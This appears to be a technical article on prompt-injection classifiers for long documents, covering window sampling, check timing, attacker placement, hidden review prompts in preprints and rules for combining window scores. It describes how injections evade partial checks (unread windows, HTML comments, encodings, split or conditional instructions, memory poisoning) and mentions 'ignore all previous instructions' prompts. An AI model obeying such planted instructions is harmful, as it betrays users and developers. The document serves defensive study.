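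Emails and uploaded files are often unique, so caching them saves little computation. The second method in NVIDIA's *Caching Instructions and Prompts* works for any document because it reuses only the computation for the classifier's instructions, as Uber does with its preamble. This matters when a generative model classifies a document in small windows. Without this reuse, a 900-token preamble in front of each of the report's 40 windows would add 36,000 tokens to process, nearly twice the length of the report.

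### Checks before and after the main model acts

All the delays above assume that the main model waits for the classifier. LiteLLM supports only this order for Prompt Shields, and Pal and colleagues chose it because their classifier has to be able to block a request. By default, OpenAI's Agents SDK starts the check and the agent together. The user waits less, but OpenAI warns that the agent may already have used tokens or run tools by the time the check flags a problem. Developers can set the agent to wait, which OpenAI recommends when starting the agent would be too costly or risky. It recommends parallel checks when a fast response matters more than wasted work.

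If the check takes 3.7 seconds and the agent sends an email after two, the check finishes 1.7 seconds too late to stop it. A developer can avoid this by running the main model and the check at the same time and having the application hold back the model's output until both finish. If the summary of the report takes five seconds to write, the user waits five seconds instead of the 8.7 it would take if the check had to finish first.

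An application can treat an agent the same way, letting it read and plan but holding every action with outside effects until the verdict arrives. The developer then has to identify those actions correctly. Even opening a web page can be one, because the address can carry private data to the site's owner.

A check can also run after the whole request has finished, perhaps overnight. Because nobody is waiting for it, it can cover every token, with generous overlap and a slower, better classifier. The computation still costs money, although it can use hardware that would otherwise be idle. The check runs too late to stop an email or a payment, but the developer can use it to identify which users an injection affected and which source to block.

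Developers can also use later checks to find out how much a faster check misses. They could run the full check on a random 1% of documents and compare its verdicts with those of the partial check that ran at the time. Uber similarly runs new policies on sampled traffic first, without affecting any user. Pal and colleagues caution that the rate of disagreement between two checks isn't an error rate until someone has established which verdicts were right.

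A quick partial check that can stop the request works well with a full check that follows. If the partial check skips the page with the injection, the full check can still find it, but by then the agent may have done what the attacker wanted.

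## How attackers exploit text the classifier does not read

Skipping part of a document is dangerous only if an attacker can put an instruction there and the main model follows it. The risk depends on how much of the document the attacker controls, what they know about the classifier, and whether they can try again after a failure.

### The attacker's position

*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who controls only the content that an application retrieves, such as an email, web page or shared document. The attacker has no access to the developer's instructions, the user's request or the model's weights, and can't watch the conversation. They can only guess what kind of task will lead the application to their text.

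Attackers vary in how much of the document they control. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and confirmed 12,075 injections. Site operators placed 80.6% of them, outside contributors such as job advertisers placed 17.6%, and users posting comments placed 1.8%. These shares count every copy, and one operator can repeat an instruction on thousands of pages. Still, operators are harder to catch with a classifier that reads only part of a page, because they control the page's length and where the instruction appears. A commenter controls only a few sentences, and the site's layout determines their position.

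Vendors often publish their classifiers' limits, as Meta and Google Cloud do. An attacker still has to guess which product an application uses, but the developer should assume that the attacker will guess correctly.

Attackers may also get several tries. *Prompt Overflow* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) assumes the attacker is a user who types into the application and gets a limited number of test queries, each answered only with "allow" or "block". Someone who plants text on a website doesn't see these answers unless they can also submit their page to the application. The developer can limit repeated submissions, but can't stop attackers from running an open classifier on their own computers.

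Zhou and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the classifier passes the text and the main model then acts on it. The chance of success is therefore

P(success) = P(classifier passes the text) × P(main model acts, given a pass).

The second factor varies widely. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials of injections from real web pages on 13 models. Compliance was highest, at 8%, among smaller models that received the page as plain text, and fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input preserved the page's structure. On the long documents that Liu and colleagues built, GPT-5.6 did what the attacker wanted in 61% of cases, compared with 8% when there was no attack. Those injections were written for the task at hand, which probably explains much of the difference between the two studies.

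Even a low success rate can be enough for an attacker if many agents read the same page. If each agent has an 8% chance of obeying and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 obeys is 1 − 0.92²⁰, or about 81%.

### Text that never reaches the classifier

A cut-off leaves the most obvious gap, because the classifier misses any instruction placed after it. The main model may also be more likely to obey an instruction there, since Liu and colleagues found that injections succeeded more often in the middle or at the end than at the front.

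Any fixed rule for choosing windows has a similar weakness. An application that always reads the first and last windows, or every tenth one, leaves the same positions unread in every document of a given length. An attacker who knows the rule can put malicious text in those positions. One who doesn't may still hit a gap by luck, and the same page will then pass the check for every visitor. If the application chooses windows at random for each check, it may still miss the text, but the page is no longer certain to pass every time.

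A classifier can also read all of its input and still miss text because the main model received a different version of the page. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an instruction in an HTML comment, a note in a page's source code that browsers don't display. An agent that receives the source will still see the instruction. About 70% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found were in places browsers don't display, including comments, metadata and the headers a server sends with a page.

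If an application gives the classifier a page's visible text but gives the main model the full source, the classifier can read all of its input and still miss the comments in the source. Coverage therefore has to be measured against the text that the main model receives, and the classifier should check that text after every conversion. The application should also fetch the page only once, because some site owners have begun to experiment with showing AI agents different content, and two requests could return different pages.

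### Text that the classifier reads but does not recognise

Context dilution can change a detector's decision. In *Confidently Wrong*, Protect AI's second detector scored the harmlessly worded instruction at 0.070 inside a document, but at an average of 0.523 on its own. With a threshold of 0.5, the application would have blocked the instruction alone and passed the document. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) describes the same problem in real résumés, where the amount of ordinary text makes the injected part hard for general-purpose detectors to isolate.

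Dilution doesn't explain every low score, however. The larger Prompt Guard 2 largely failed to detect harmful instructions even when they stood alone, scoring them only 0.105, compared with 0.072 when they were embedded in more text.

Chang and colleagues describe two other ways an instruction can get past a classifier that reads it. An attacker can write the instruction in a language or encoding that the main model understands but a small classifier may not, although the classifier may still reject text that looks odd. An attacker can also split an instruction between sources that the classifier scores separately. In one publicly documented attack on the coding agent Devin, two web pages each supplied part of the instructions, and the agent combined them.

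### Instructions that wait

Szczepaniak and colleagues study "explosive prompts", which are injections that take effect only if some condition is met later in the conversation. The application retrieves the document containing the injection, and the main model completes the user's request as usual. The injected instruction stays in the conversation history and takes effect when a later, harmless message from the user meets the condition.

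A test on seven models compared immediate and conditional injections in 896 matched pairs. Each pair shared the same malicious goal and document, but one version demanded immediate action and the other was conditional. On average, the models carried out 2.4% of the immediate instructions and 16.5% of the conditional ones. xAI's Grok-4.20 carried out none of the immediate instructions but 34.2% of the conditional ones, while two Qwen models carried out only 2.1% of the conditional ones. On nine commercial agents, the conditional form succeeded 43% to 83% of the time, compared with at most 3% for the immediate form. Each of those rates comes from only 30 attempts, so the differences between products mean little.

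An attacker could in principle set the condition to a particular person, a type of work or a date. The paper raises these possibilities but leaves them for later testing.

The delay matters for classifiers that check only new text, because when the condition is met, the new message is harmless and the document is several turns old. Rescanning the whole history would help if the first check had skipped the passage, but the same classifier reading the same windows would produce the same result. The classifier therefore has to catch the instruction when the document arrives, as Szczepaniak and colleagues also conclude. In their tests, Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist injections, carried out none of the immediate instructions but 11.8% of the conditional ones, all at the later turn.

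An attacker's instruction can persist after the conversation ends. Chang and colleagues describe an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot in which a document about Albert Einstein caused the assistant to save a malicious rule in its long-term memory. Deleting the document wouldn't remove the rule, which the assistant might later treat as trusted guidance. Developers of assistants with long-term memory need to check what the assistant saves to memory as well as what it reads.

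### What full coverage can fix

A classifier that reads every token of the main model's input has no gaps from cut-offs or window choice, but it is no better at recognising a diluted, divided or conditional instruction. Zhou and colleagues found that instructions spread thinly across a long document can get past a classifier even when it reads every window.

If a classifier recognises 60% of the injected passages it receives, having it read the whole document can raise its recall only to about 60%, plus the occasional attacked document it flags because of a false alarm on harmless text. Defending against the remaining attacks requires a better classifier, or limits on what the main model can do after reading untrusted content.

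### Hidden prompts in research papers

In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported that researchers had hidden requests for favourable reviews in 17 preprints, papers posted before peer review, using white or tiny type. Nature then found 18 such preprints in its own investigation, all related to computer science, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*. Their authors listed 44 institutions in 11 countries.

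One of the prompts was at the end of an abstract and another was in a results section. A classifier that reads only the first 512 tokens would probably receive the one in the abstract. It would almost certainly miss the other, because results usually come several pages into a paper.

Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, also found 18 papers with hidden prompts and published the wording. Twelve of the prompts tell the model to ignore all previous instructions, which is the kind of attack that Meta trained Prompt Guard 2 to flag. The other six never mention earlier instructions. Three tell a language model to recommend acceptance, and three give a detailed outline, about 140 words long, of a glowing review. A classifier that looks for explicit overrides could therefore read all 18 papers in full and still miss a third of the prompts.

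Lin found the papers by searching for known phrases, so his count is a lower bound. It also misses any prompts that authors hid in the version they submitted for review and removed before posting the paper. The prompts' effect on reviews is unclear. In Lin's tests, they had no effect when the user explicitly asked for a critical review, but he cites other research in which injected text raised average review scores from 5.34 to 7.99.

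Some authors defended the prompts as traps for reviewers who use AI against the rules. Lin doubts this, since a trap would work just as well without asking for praise. Conference organisers have since set their own traps, according to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, by hiding instructions in papers sent out for review that tell a language model to use telltale phrases. A classifier should flag these too, because they divert the model from its task, but the flag alone doesn't show that the paper's author did anything wrong.

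Lin suggests comparing the text extracted from a file with the text that optical character recognition finds in an image of the page. White type appears only in the extracted text. This test works whatever the instruction says and wherever it is, as long as the application renders every page, but it can't find an instruction in ordinary visible type.

### How web firewalls handle oversized requests

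Web security had this problem before language models did. A web application firewall checks requests to a website for known attacks, such as database commands typed into a form. AWS WAF, Amazon's firewall, inspects only the first 8 KB of a request's body for some services. For others it inspects the first 16 KB by default, and customers can raise the limit to 64 KB. If the firewall allows the request, the website receives all of it, including the part the firewall never inspected.

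In English text, 8 KB is about 2,000 tokens, or a tenth of the 20,000-token report. The 64 KB maximum would cover 82% of it, but AWS charges extra for inspecting bodies above 16 KB.

For each rule that inspects the body, the customer chooses what happens when a request is too large:

| Option | What the firewall does | Equivalent for a document classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | Inspects the part within the limit | Scores the opening and ignores the rest |
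| Match | Treats the request as matching the rule, without inspecting it | Flags every document that is too long |
| No match | Treats the request as not matching the rule, without inspecting it | Treats every document that is too long as clean |

Continue is the default outside AWS's web console and has the same weakness as truncation. Match prevents this bypass if the rule blocks whatever it matches, but it also blocks every harmless request that exceeds the limit. No match is the worst choice for a rule that looks for attacks, because an attacker can avoid the rule entirely by exceeding the limit. It is the safe choice when the firewall blocks everything by default and the rule lists what to allow. Developers face the same choice when Model Armor returns EXECUTION_SKIPPED.

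AWS advises customers to block oversized requests and write exceptions for legitimate ones, such as uploads to a particular address. This is reasonable for a website where most forms are short, but an application that summarises reports would need an exception for nearly everything it receives, and each exception would let a document through without a full check. Having the classifier read the document in windows avoids that problem, and none of the three firewall options offers an equivalent.

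## The chance that a sample catches an injected passage

An application that can't run its classifier on a whole document can choose which windows to check at random, so that an attacker can't count on any position being safe. But a random sample has a poor chance of catching a single injected paragraph unless the classifier reads most of the text. Literature searches have found no published test of an injection detector on randomly chosen windows, so the detection rates below are calculated, except for measurements from named studies.

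### One passage in one window

Suppose a document has *n* windows, exactly one of them contains the injected passage, and the classifier reads *k* of them, with every selection of *k* windows equally likely. The chance that the selection includes the right window is *k*/*n*. If the classifier flags that window with probability *r* when it reads it (its recall on a single window), then

P(detection) = *r* × *k* / *n*.

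The 20,000-token report has 40 adjoining windows. With eight reads and a recall of 0.9, the chance of catching the injected passage is 0.9 × 8 / 40 = 18%, so 82 out of 100 attacked reports would pass.

Each window the developer adds, from the first to the fortieth, raises the chance of detection by 2.25 percentage points. A modest sample therefore can't provide most of the benefit of a full reading, and reaching 80% detection takes 36 of the 40 windows.

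The chance of detection is recall times coverage, so a fast, weaker classifier can detect more attacks than a slow, stronger one. In 100 milliseconds on one A100, the larger Prompt Guard 2 can process one window of the report and the smaller one can process five. At Meta's published recall rates of 97.5% and 88.7%, the larger model would detect 2.4% of single-passage attacks and the smaller one 11.1%. Processing five windows also raises the risk of a false alarm, but the difference in detection is large enough that the smaller model is probably the better choice at this budget.

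The formula assumes that no cut divides the passage. For the 100-token paragraph, a cut does so at about 19% of the possible positions. Eight random reads then have a 36.4% chance of including at least one of the two fragments, but only a 3.6% chance of including both.

Overlapping windows keep the paragraph from being split when the classifier reads every window, but they don't improve the odds for a sample of fixed size. At a stride of 256, the report has 78 windows instead of 40, and in most positions the paragraph fits entirely inside two of them. But eight reads cover a smaller share of the 78 windows, which cancels the gain. The chance of reading the whole paragraph is about 16% with or without overlap.

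### Several copies

Now suppose the attacker puts a copy of the passage in each of *m* different windows. The classifier misses them all only if its *k* reads fall among the other *n* − *m* windows, so the chance of reading at least one copy is

1 − C(*n* − *m*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. For eight reads out of 40:

| Windows with a copy | Chance of reading at least one |
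|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% |
| 2 | 36.4% |
| 3 | 49.8% |
| 5 | 69.4% |
| 10 | 92.4% |

With three copies and a recall of 0.9, the chance of detection is 45.7% if the classifier's errors on the copies are independent. It is 44.8% if the classifier recognises either all the copies or none, which is more realistic for identical text.

A site operator who pastes the same line into every section of a page therefore makes it much easier to catch. A careful attacker won't do this if one copy is enough to influence the main model, so a developer should plan for the first row of the table.

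The nearest published measurement comes from research on training models with questions generated from documents. *Self-Study Reconsidered* (2026) spread between 5 and 70 copies of an inserted passage across each document, sampled 4,096 chunks and counted how many contained a copy. With five copies, 6.3% to 8.9% of chunks contained a whole copy, depending on the collection of documents. Eight independent draws at those rates would include a whole copy at most 41% to 53% of the time. These figures are upper limits because the rates are averages, and the sample does worse than the average suggests in documents where copies are rarer.

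Chunks can also cut off part of the inserted text. With 50 copies per document, 82.7% of the chunks from one collection contained at least half a copy, but only 27.0% contained a whole one. The experiment did not test a detector, so it shows how often samples include inserted text, not how often a classifier would flag it.

### Why small samples work for storage audits

Random checks have a good reputation in computer security partly because they work very well for checking remote storage. A client stores a large file on a server it doesn't trust, deletes its own copy, and later wants to check that the server still has the whole file. Ateniese, Burns and colleagues devised a way for the server to prove that it holds a random set of the file's blocks without sending them back (*Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores*, 2007).

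The journal article *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession* gives an example in which a server has corrupted 1% of a file's 10,000 blocks. Checking 460 random blocks detects the corruption with a probability above 99%. In the paper's experiments, sampling cut the time to verify a 64 MB file from 1.8 seconds to about 0.4 seconds.

If a server has corrupted 1% of a file's blocks, each randomly chosen block has a 99% chance of being intact, so the chance that all 460 sampled blocks are intact is about 0.99⁴⁶⁰, or 1%. This calculation doesn't depend on the file's size, so 460 blocks would still give about a 99% chance of detecting the corruption in a file with a million blocks.

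An injection can fit in a single window, however long the document is. If only one block in 10,000 were bad, 460 reads would find it 4.6% of the time, and a 99% chance would take 9,900 reads. To keep the same chance of detection, the sample has to grow in proportion to the document. Eight windows are 20% of the report but 2% of a document ten times as long. If a developer fixes the number of windows instead of the share, anyone who controls a page's length can lower the odds of detection by adding ordinary text.

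Ateniese and colleagues note that spot checks can't detect very small corruptions, such as one byte, so they add redundancy to the file with an error-correcting code before the client uploads it. The client can then repair minor damage, and a server can do lasting harm only by corrupting many blocks, which a small sample will detect. With reasonable settings, this improved the guarantee from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 billion.

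This works because the client prepares the file before the server can alter it. An application that fetches a web page has no trusted original to repair the page from, and the attacker needs only one paragraph to go undetected.

### Selection rules that the attacker knows

The table compares five rules for choosing which eight of the report's 40 windows to read. An attacker who knows the rule, but not any random numbers it uses, places one or three copies of an injection where they are least likely to be read.

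| Selection rule | One copy | Three copies |
|---|---|---|
| The first eight windows | 0% | 0% |
| Every fifth window, always from the same start | 0% | 0% |
| Every fifth window, from a secret random start | 20% | 20% |
| One random window from each group of five | 20% | 48.8% |
| Eight random windows from all 40 | 20% | 49.8% |

If an attacker inserts a single copy at a random position, each of the five rules would include it in the sample 20% of the time. The rules would therefore score equally in a test with randomly placed injections, even though two of them offer no protection against an attacker who knows which rule is in use.

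A secret start protects against a single copy of the passage but is weak against several. If the attacker spaces three copies five windows apart, a classifier that reads every fifth window will read all of them or none. Goldberg and Rexford (2007), in *Security Vulnerabilities and Solutions for Packet Sampling*, found the same flaw in network monitoring, where a device inspects only some of the data packets passing through it. If the device samples at regular intervals and a sender spaces packets by the same interval, the device is likely to miss them all.

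Stratified sampling takes one random window from each group of five. It is about one percentage point less likely than a free choice of eight windows to catch at least one of three copies of an injected passage, but it leaves no long gaps. Any nine consecutive windows include a complete group, so the classifier always reads part of an attack that fills all nine. Eight freely chosen windows would miss that attack about 10% of the time. Both rules are reasonable, and they are equally likely to catch a single short passage.

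The random numbers have to be unpredictable. Goldberg and Rexford recommend a cryptographic random number generator and show that independent random selection then stays secure even if an adversary knows every past choice. This matters for applications that reveal something about which text they sampled, for instance by quoting the suspicious sentence in an error message. If the application draws new windows for every check, that information doesn't help an attacker predict the next draw.

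Some developers may want the selection to be reproducible so that they can investigate a decision later. They could derive it from a hash of the document, but an attacker who knows the hash function could keep changing the document until the selection misses the injected passage. Including a secret key in the hash prevents this. Drawing fresh random numbers and recording which windows the classifier read is simpler, and the record is just as useful for an investigation.

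### Why equal chances give the best guarantee

If the classifier always reads *k* of a document's *n* windows, the windows' probabilities of being read add up to *k*, whatever the selection rule, so their average is *k*/*n*. An attacker who knows the rule puts the passage in the window with the lowest probability. That probability can't be higher than the average, so no rule can guarantee more than a *k*/*n* chance of reading the passage, and a rule can guarantee *k*/*n* only if every window is equally likely to be read.

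If the attacker chooses a window uniformly at random, any rule that reads eight of the 40 windows will include it exactly 20% of the time. The defender can guarantee a 20% chance of reading the injected window and the attacker can prevent a higher one, so neither gains by departing from equal chances. *Detecting Network Intrusion via Sampling* (2003) applies this kind of reasoning to computer networks, where an intruder picks a path to minimise the chance of detection and an operator has a limited budget for inspecting packets.

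The argument holds only if the classifier recognises the passage equally well in every window and the passage is equally useful to the attacker wherever it is. The second condition is sometimes false.

### Reading more where attacks work better

When Liu and colleagues placed injections in code under review, the attacks succeeded 53% of the time at the front, 85% in the middle and 87% at the end. An application that samples each third of the text equally would therefore take too much of its sample from the front.

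Let *v* be the success rate of an unread injection in one third of the document and *p* the probability that the classifier reads it there. If the classifier recognises everything it reads, the attacker's chance of success is

*v* × (1 − *p*).

With a budget of half the text, reading every part at the same rate sets *p* to 0.5 everywhere. The attacker's chance of success is then 26.5% at the front, 42.5% in the middle and 43.5% at the end, so an informed attacker would choose the end.

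The developer can lower that 43.5% by moving reads from the front to the later thirds until all three chances are the same. Call the common value *c*. Then *p* = 1 − *c*/*v* in each third, and the three probabilities have to add up to 1.5, which is half of three thirds. So

*c* = 1.5 / (1/0.53 + 1/0.85 + 1/0.87) = 0.356.

The probabilities come to 0.33, 0.58 and 0.59, and the attacker's best chance falls from 43.5% to 35.6%. Any further shift would raise the risk somewhere. If recall is 0.9 rather than perfect, the same method lowers the attacker's best chance from 47.9% to 39.2%.

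Code review is the most favourable of the four tasks that Liu and colleagues tested. Applying the calculation to all of them gives:

| Task | Success at front, middle, end | Attacker's best chance, equal reading | Attacker's best chance, weighted reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code review | 53%, 85%, 87% | 43.5% | 35.6% |
| Email summary | 62%, 71%, 70% | 35.5% | 33.7% |
| Paper review | 92%, 100%, 100% | 50.0% | 48.6% |
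| Résumé screening | 100%, 100%, 100% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

Only code review gains enough to justify the effort. The success rates come from one small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and another model may respond differently to position. Each task used 100 documents, so sampling error alone could put each rate off by up to about ten percentage points.

Errors in these rates matter more when the budget is small. If the classifier can read only 20% of a code review, the best plan under the measured rates is to read only from the middle and end, because an injection in the front third succeeds only 53% of the time even when unread. This lowers the attacker's best chance of success from 69.6% under equal reading to 60.2%. But if the main model is actually as vulnerable at the front as at the end, the same plan gives the attacker an 87% chance, while equal reading keeps it at 69.6%. A developer without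 good measurements for their own model should stay close to equal reading, and even one with good measurements should give every position some chance of being read.

### Letting a cheap filter choose most of the windows

Random selection does not use the content of the windows. If the application can run a check that takes very little compute on all 40 windows, such as a search for suspicious phrases, it can rank them and send the highest-ranked ones to the classifier.

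Suppose the classifier has eight reads. Six go to the filter's top choices and two to random windows among the other 34. If the injected window is among the filter's top six in 80% of attacks, the chance that the classifier reads it is

0.80 + 0.20 × 2/34 = 81.2%.

That is four times the chance from eight random reads. With a recall of 0.9 on each window, the application would detect 73.1% of attacks. The 80% is an assumption, and the result depends almost entirely on it. A filter that ranked windows at random would put the injected one in its top six only 15% of the time, and the total chance of reading it would fall to 20%, the same as with eight random reads.

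Attackers will try to write injections that the filter ranks low. If an injected passage stays out of the top six, the two random reads have a 5.9% chance of including it, compared with 20% if every read were random. The filter therefore improves detection of ordinary attacks but removes most of the protection against attacks written to evade it.

The developer can choose a different balance:

| Reads chosen by the filter | Random reads | Chance of reading an attack that evades the filter |
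|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 20.0% |
| 2 | 6 | 15.8% |
| 4 | 4 | 11.1% |
| 6 | 2 | 5.9% |
| 8 | 0 | 0% |

To choose a row, the developer has to estimate how many attackers will adapt to the filter. The last row is a poor choice even if few do, because an attack that evades the filter would never reach the classifier, and the developer might not find out that it exists. Two random reads occasionally reveal what the filter is missing.

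An attacker who controls the whole page can also fill the top six places with harmless text that the filter scores as suspicious. Few documents have many high-ranking windows, so an application can respond to one that does by running the classifier on all of it. Manuals and articles about prompt injection would also trigger a full reading, but this would only add computation as long as the classifier labels them harmless.

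### Finding a campaign without stopping it

Sampling works much better for finding out that an attack is going on than for protecting each user from it. Suppose an attacker puts the same injection in 20 documents, once in each, and the application reads a random 20% of every document with perfect recall. The chance that it notices at least one copy is

1 − 0.8²⁰ = 98.8%.

Yet each copy still has an 80% chance of passing, so the developer should expect 16 of the 20 to reach the main model. A report that the check "detects 98.8% of campaigns" would be accurate but would badly mislead users about their own risk.

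Far fewer copies can pass if the developer reacts quickly. If the documents arrive one at a time and the application blocks every later copy as soon as it finds the first, about four pass on average. If all 20 arrive before anyone reacts, the average is still 16. The result depends on how soon the application starts blocking after an alarm and whether the block also stops copies with slightly different wording.

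An injection is also harder to discover at very low coverage. At 20% coverage, the application needs 14 documents containing the injection for a 95% chance of noticing it. At 2.5%, or one window in 40, it needs 119. A small application may never receive that many copies, whereas a provider that checks text for thousands of customers might receive them in a day.

Once developers know the wording of an attack, they can search stored documents for it, which takes far less compute than running a classifier. They still need to check the matches, because the same strings also appear in tutorials, source-code examples and news articles about prompt injection. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed only 15,387 injections among 31,206 candidate pattern matches. A search for a complete copied passage should produce fewer false matches than these patterns did, though an article that quotes the attack would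 still match.

A developer who mainly wants to discover campaigns can also have the classifier read all of one document in five instead of a fifth of every document. If the documents are of similar length, the classifier reads about the same amount of text and has about the same 98.8% chance of noticing the campaign. Reading whole documents is better for measuring how many attacks there are, because overlapping windows can keep each passage whole. Reading part of every document is better when attackers repeat the injection within a document. With three copies in each document, the chance of reading at least one is 49.8% per document, compared with 20% if the classifier reads one document in five.

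### Repeated checks of the same document

Applications often receive the same document more than once. An attacker may submit it repeatedly until it passes, or many users may ask about the same web page. In both cases, the chance of catching an injected passage depends on what the application stores between checks.

If the application keeps no record of flagged documents and draws new windows each time, an attacker can improve the odds by resubmitting the same document. Even when the classifier reads 36 of 40 windows with perfect recall, an injected document has a 10% chance of passing on each attempt. After ten attempts, the chance that it has passed at least once is 65%. The application therefore needs to record flagged documents and refuse them when they are resubmitted.

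If a classifier checks the same windows every time it sees a document, an attacker gains nothing by resubmitting it. But a document that passes once will pass every time, so an attacker can test it and then distribute it. Goldberg and Rexford describe this as a replay attack on samplers that select packets with a secret key. They advise changing the key whenever information about past selections leaks.

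The best combination is to remember the documents that the classifier flagged and to read different windows of those that passed. Suppose 20 users open the same injected report, one after another, and the classifier reads eight of its 40 windows each time with perfect recall:

| Rule for repeated checks | Average number of users whose main model receives the injection |
|---|---|
| Same eight windows every time | 16 |
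| Eight new random windows each time, with a block after the first flag | 4 |
| Eight random windows not read before, with a block after the first flag | 2 |

The average is 16 users, but either all 20 receive the injection or none do. If the application avoids rereading windows, it covers the whole report in five checks, so at most four users can receive the injection. This requires a record of which windows the classifier has read and, as with stored verdicts, text that doesn't change between visits.

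Sampling without such a record is wasteful over many rounds. *Runtime Observability for Heterogeneous Attention Memory* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses random spot checks to find corrupted entries in the memory that a language model keeps while it generates text. The checker draws from 1,024 slots and can draw the same slot again. At 32 slots per round, it needs 148 rounds, or 4,736 reads, for a 99% chance of finding one bad slot, while reading every slot once would take 1,024 reads.

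In Wei and colleagues' experiment, the checker found only two of four corrupted slots, although each had a calculated 88% chance of being found. They estimated the chance of finding so few at about 7%, so the result may have been bad luck, but four slots are too few to confirm the formula.

An injected document, like a corrupted memory slot, can do damage before a later check catches it. The first user to open the report has a 20% chance of protection under each of the three rules in the table. If many people are expected to open a document, it makes more sense to run the classifier once on the full text before anyone opens it, and store the verdict.

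Repeated checks also cause more false alarms. A harmless document with one misleading paragraph will probably pass the first check, but after enough visits the classifier will read that paragraph, and a permanent block would then make the document unavailable to everyone. A flag from a repeated sample should therefore lead to a full check, ideally with a better classifier, before the block becomes permanent.

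## Combining window scores into one decision

The aggregation rule determines whether one high window score is enough to block a document. It also strongly affects how many harmless documents the application blocks.

### Five rules on ten scores

Suppose a classifier gives the ten windows of a document these scores, in order: 0.02, 0.05, 0.01, 0.10, 0.03, 0.94, 0.04, 0.20, 0.02 and 0.08. The sixth window contains an injection. Without the injection, that window would score 0.04 and the others would stay the same. Five common rules give these results:

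| Rule | Calculation | With the injection | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | The highest score | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Mean | The average of all scores | 0.149 | 0.059 |
| Mean of the top three | The average of the three highest scores | 0.413 | 0.127 |
| Count | The number of windows above 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Noisy-OR | One minus the product of (1 − score) over all windows | 0.967 | 0.465 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the maximum rule and noisy-OR flag the attacked document, but the mean and the mean of the top three scores do not. Counting flagged windows gives the same result as the maximum rule if the developer requires only one, but misses the attack if the developer requires two.

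With a lower threshold, such as 0.1, the mean would work here but not in a long document. With 78 windows, raising one score from 0.04 to 0.94 adds only 0.012 to the mean, which is probably less than the ordinary variation between harmless documents. The mean of the top three scores doesn't have this problem, because each of them counts for a third of it however long the document is.

Averaging the top three window scores or requiring two flagged windows makes the application less sensitive to a single false alarm. But a short injection can also produce just one high score, so these rules make it easier to miss. Overlapping the windows helps a little. With 512-token windows at a stride of 256, a 100-token paragraph fits entirely within two windows at about 61% of its possible positions, and within only one at the rest.

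Noisy-OR treats each score as the probability that a window is hostile and calculates the probability that at least one is. Many small scores can therefore produce a high combined score. The harmless version of the document reaches 0.465 although no window scores above 0.20, and a document twice as long with the same scores would reach 0.714. A harmless report with 78 windows that all score 0.02 would reach 0.79.

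### Multiple-instance learning

Machine-learning researchers call this problem multiple-instance learning. A program labels a "bag" of items, and its training data may give labels only for the bags. According to *Multi-View Attention Multiple-Instance Learning Enhanced by LLM Reasoning for Cognitive Distortion Detection* (2025), the method began with a 1997 paper on predicting drug activity and later spread to images and text. The standard assumption is that a bag is positive if at least one item in it is positive. Injection detection fits this assumption well because one hostile passage makes a document hostile.

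*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) points out that the maximum rule implements this assumption directly. Noisy-OR also follows from it, but only if the items are independent. Neighbouring windows are rarely independent, and overlapping ones share text. If one odd sentence gives two overlapping windows a score of 0.4 each, noisy-OR counts it twice and returns 0.64.

In *Comparing the Max and Noisy-Or Pooling Functions in Multiple Instance Learning*, Wang, Li and Metze (2018) used each rule to train a speech recogniser on recordings labelled only with the speech sounds that occurred somewhere in them. The error rate was 40.7% with the maximum rule and 91.5% with noisy-OR. In one recording of 130 frames, a sound scored about 0.02 in every frame, which noisy-OR combined into 0.93 for the whole recording. That was already close to the correct value of 1, so training did not push up the score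 in the frames where the sound occurred.

The two rules did about equally well on a task that only required deciding whether a sound occurred in a recording. Noisy-OR can therefore work for a yes-or-no decision if the developer trains the model with it and tunes the thresholds. A developer who applies it to the scores of a ready-made injection detector can only adjust the thresholds.

Averaging window scores can also work better than taking the maximum. In *A Comparison of Five Multiple Instance Learning Pooling Functions*, Wang, Li and Metze (2018) found that the mean detected sounds in ten-second recordings better than the maximum, with an F1 of 50.0 against 45.3. F1 combines recall with precision (the share of flagged items that are positive), here on a scale of 0 to 100. Averaging may have worked because a sound can last for much of a ten-second recording. The gap shrank to 53.8 against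 52.6 when they trained on two million recordings instead of about 50,000.

They preferred a compromise called linear softmax, a weighted average in which each score is its own weight (the sum of the squared scores divided by the sum of the scores). It gives 0.635 for the attacked document above and 0.108 for the harmless one. Many low scores can still dilute a high one. With one window at 0.94 and 77 at 0.02, the result is 0.369.

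Rules that require many positive items suit problems where the signal is widespread. *Classifying and Segmenting Microscopy Images Using Convolutional Multiple Instance Learning* (2015) introduced "noisy-AND", which gives an image a high score only when the average score of its parts passes a learned threshold. This makes sense for a drug that affects most of the cells in an image. *Safe responses matter* (2026) similarly treats a model's answer as harmful when enough of its tokens show harmful signals. An injected paragraph in a 50-page report may never reach such a threshold, so the maximum rule is the natural starting point for injections.

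### How false alarms grow with length

Under the maximum rule, a harmless document passes only if every one of its windows passes. Let *a* be the chance of a false alarm in one window and *n* the number of windows. If errors in different windows are independent, all *n* windows pass with probability (1 − *a*)ⁿ, so

P(harmless document flagged) = 1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ.

To keep the document's false positive rate at a target *d*, the developer needs a window rate of

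*a* = 1 − (1 − *d*)^(1/*n*).

| Document | Windows | Flagged at *a* = 0.1% | Flagged at *a* = 1% | Window rate needed for *d* = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One window | 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 1% |
| 20,000 tokens, no overlap | 40 | 3.9% | 33% | 0.025% |
| 20,000 tokens, stride 256 | 78 | 7.5% | 54% | 0.013% |
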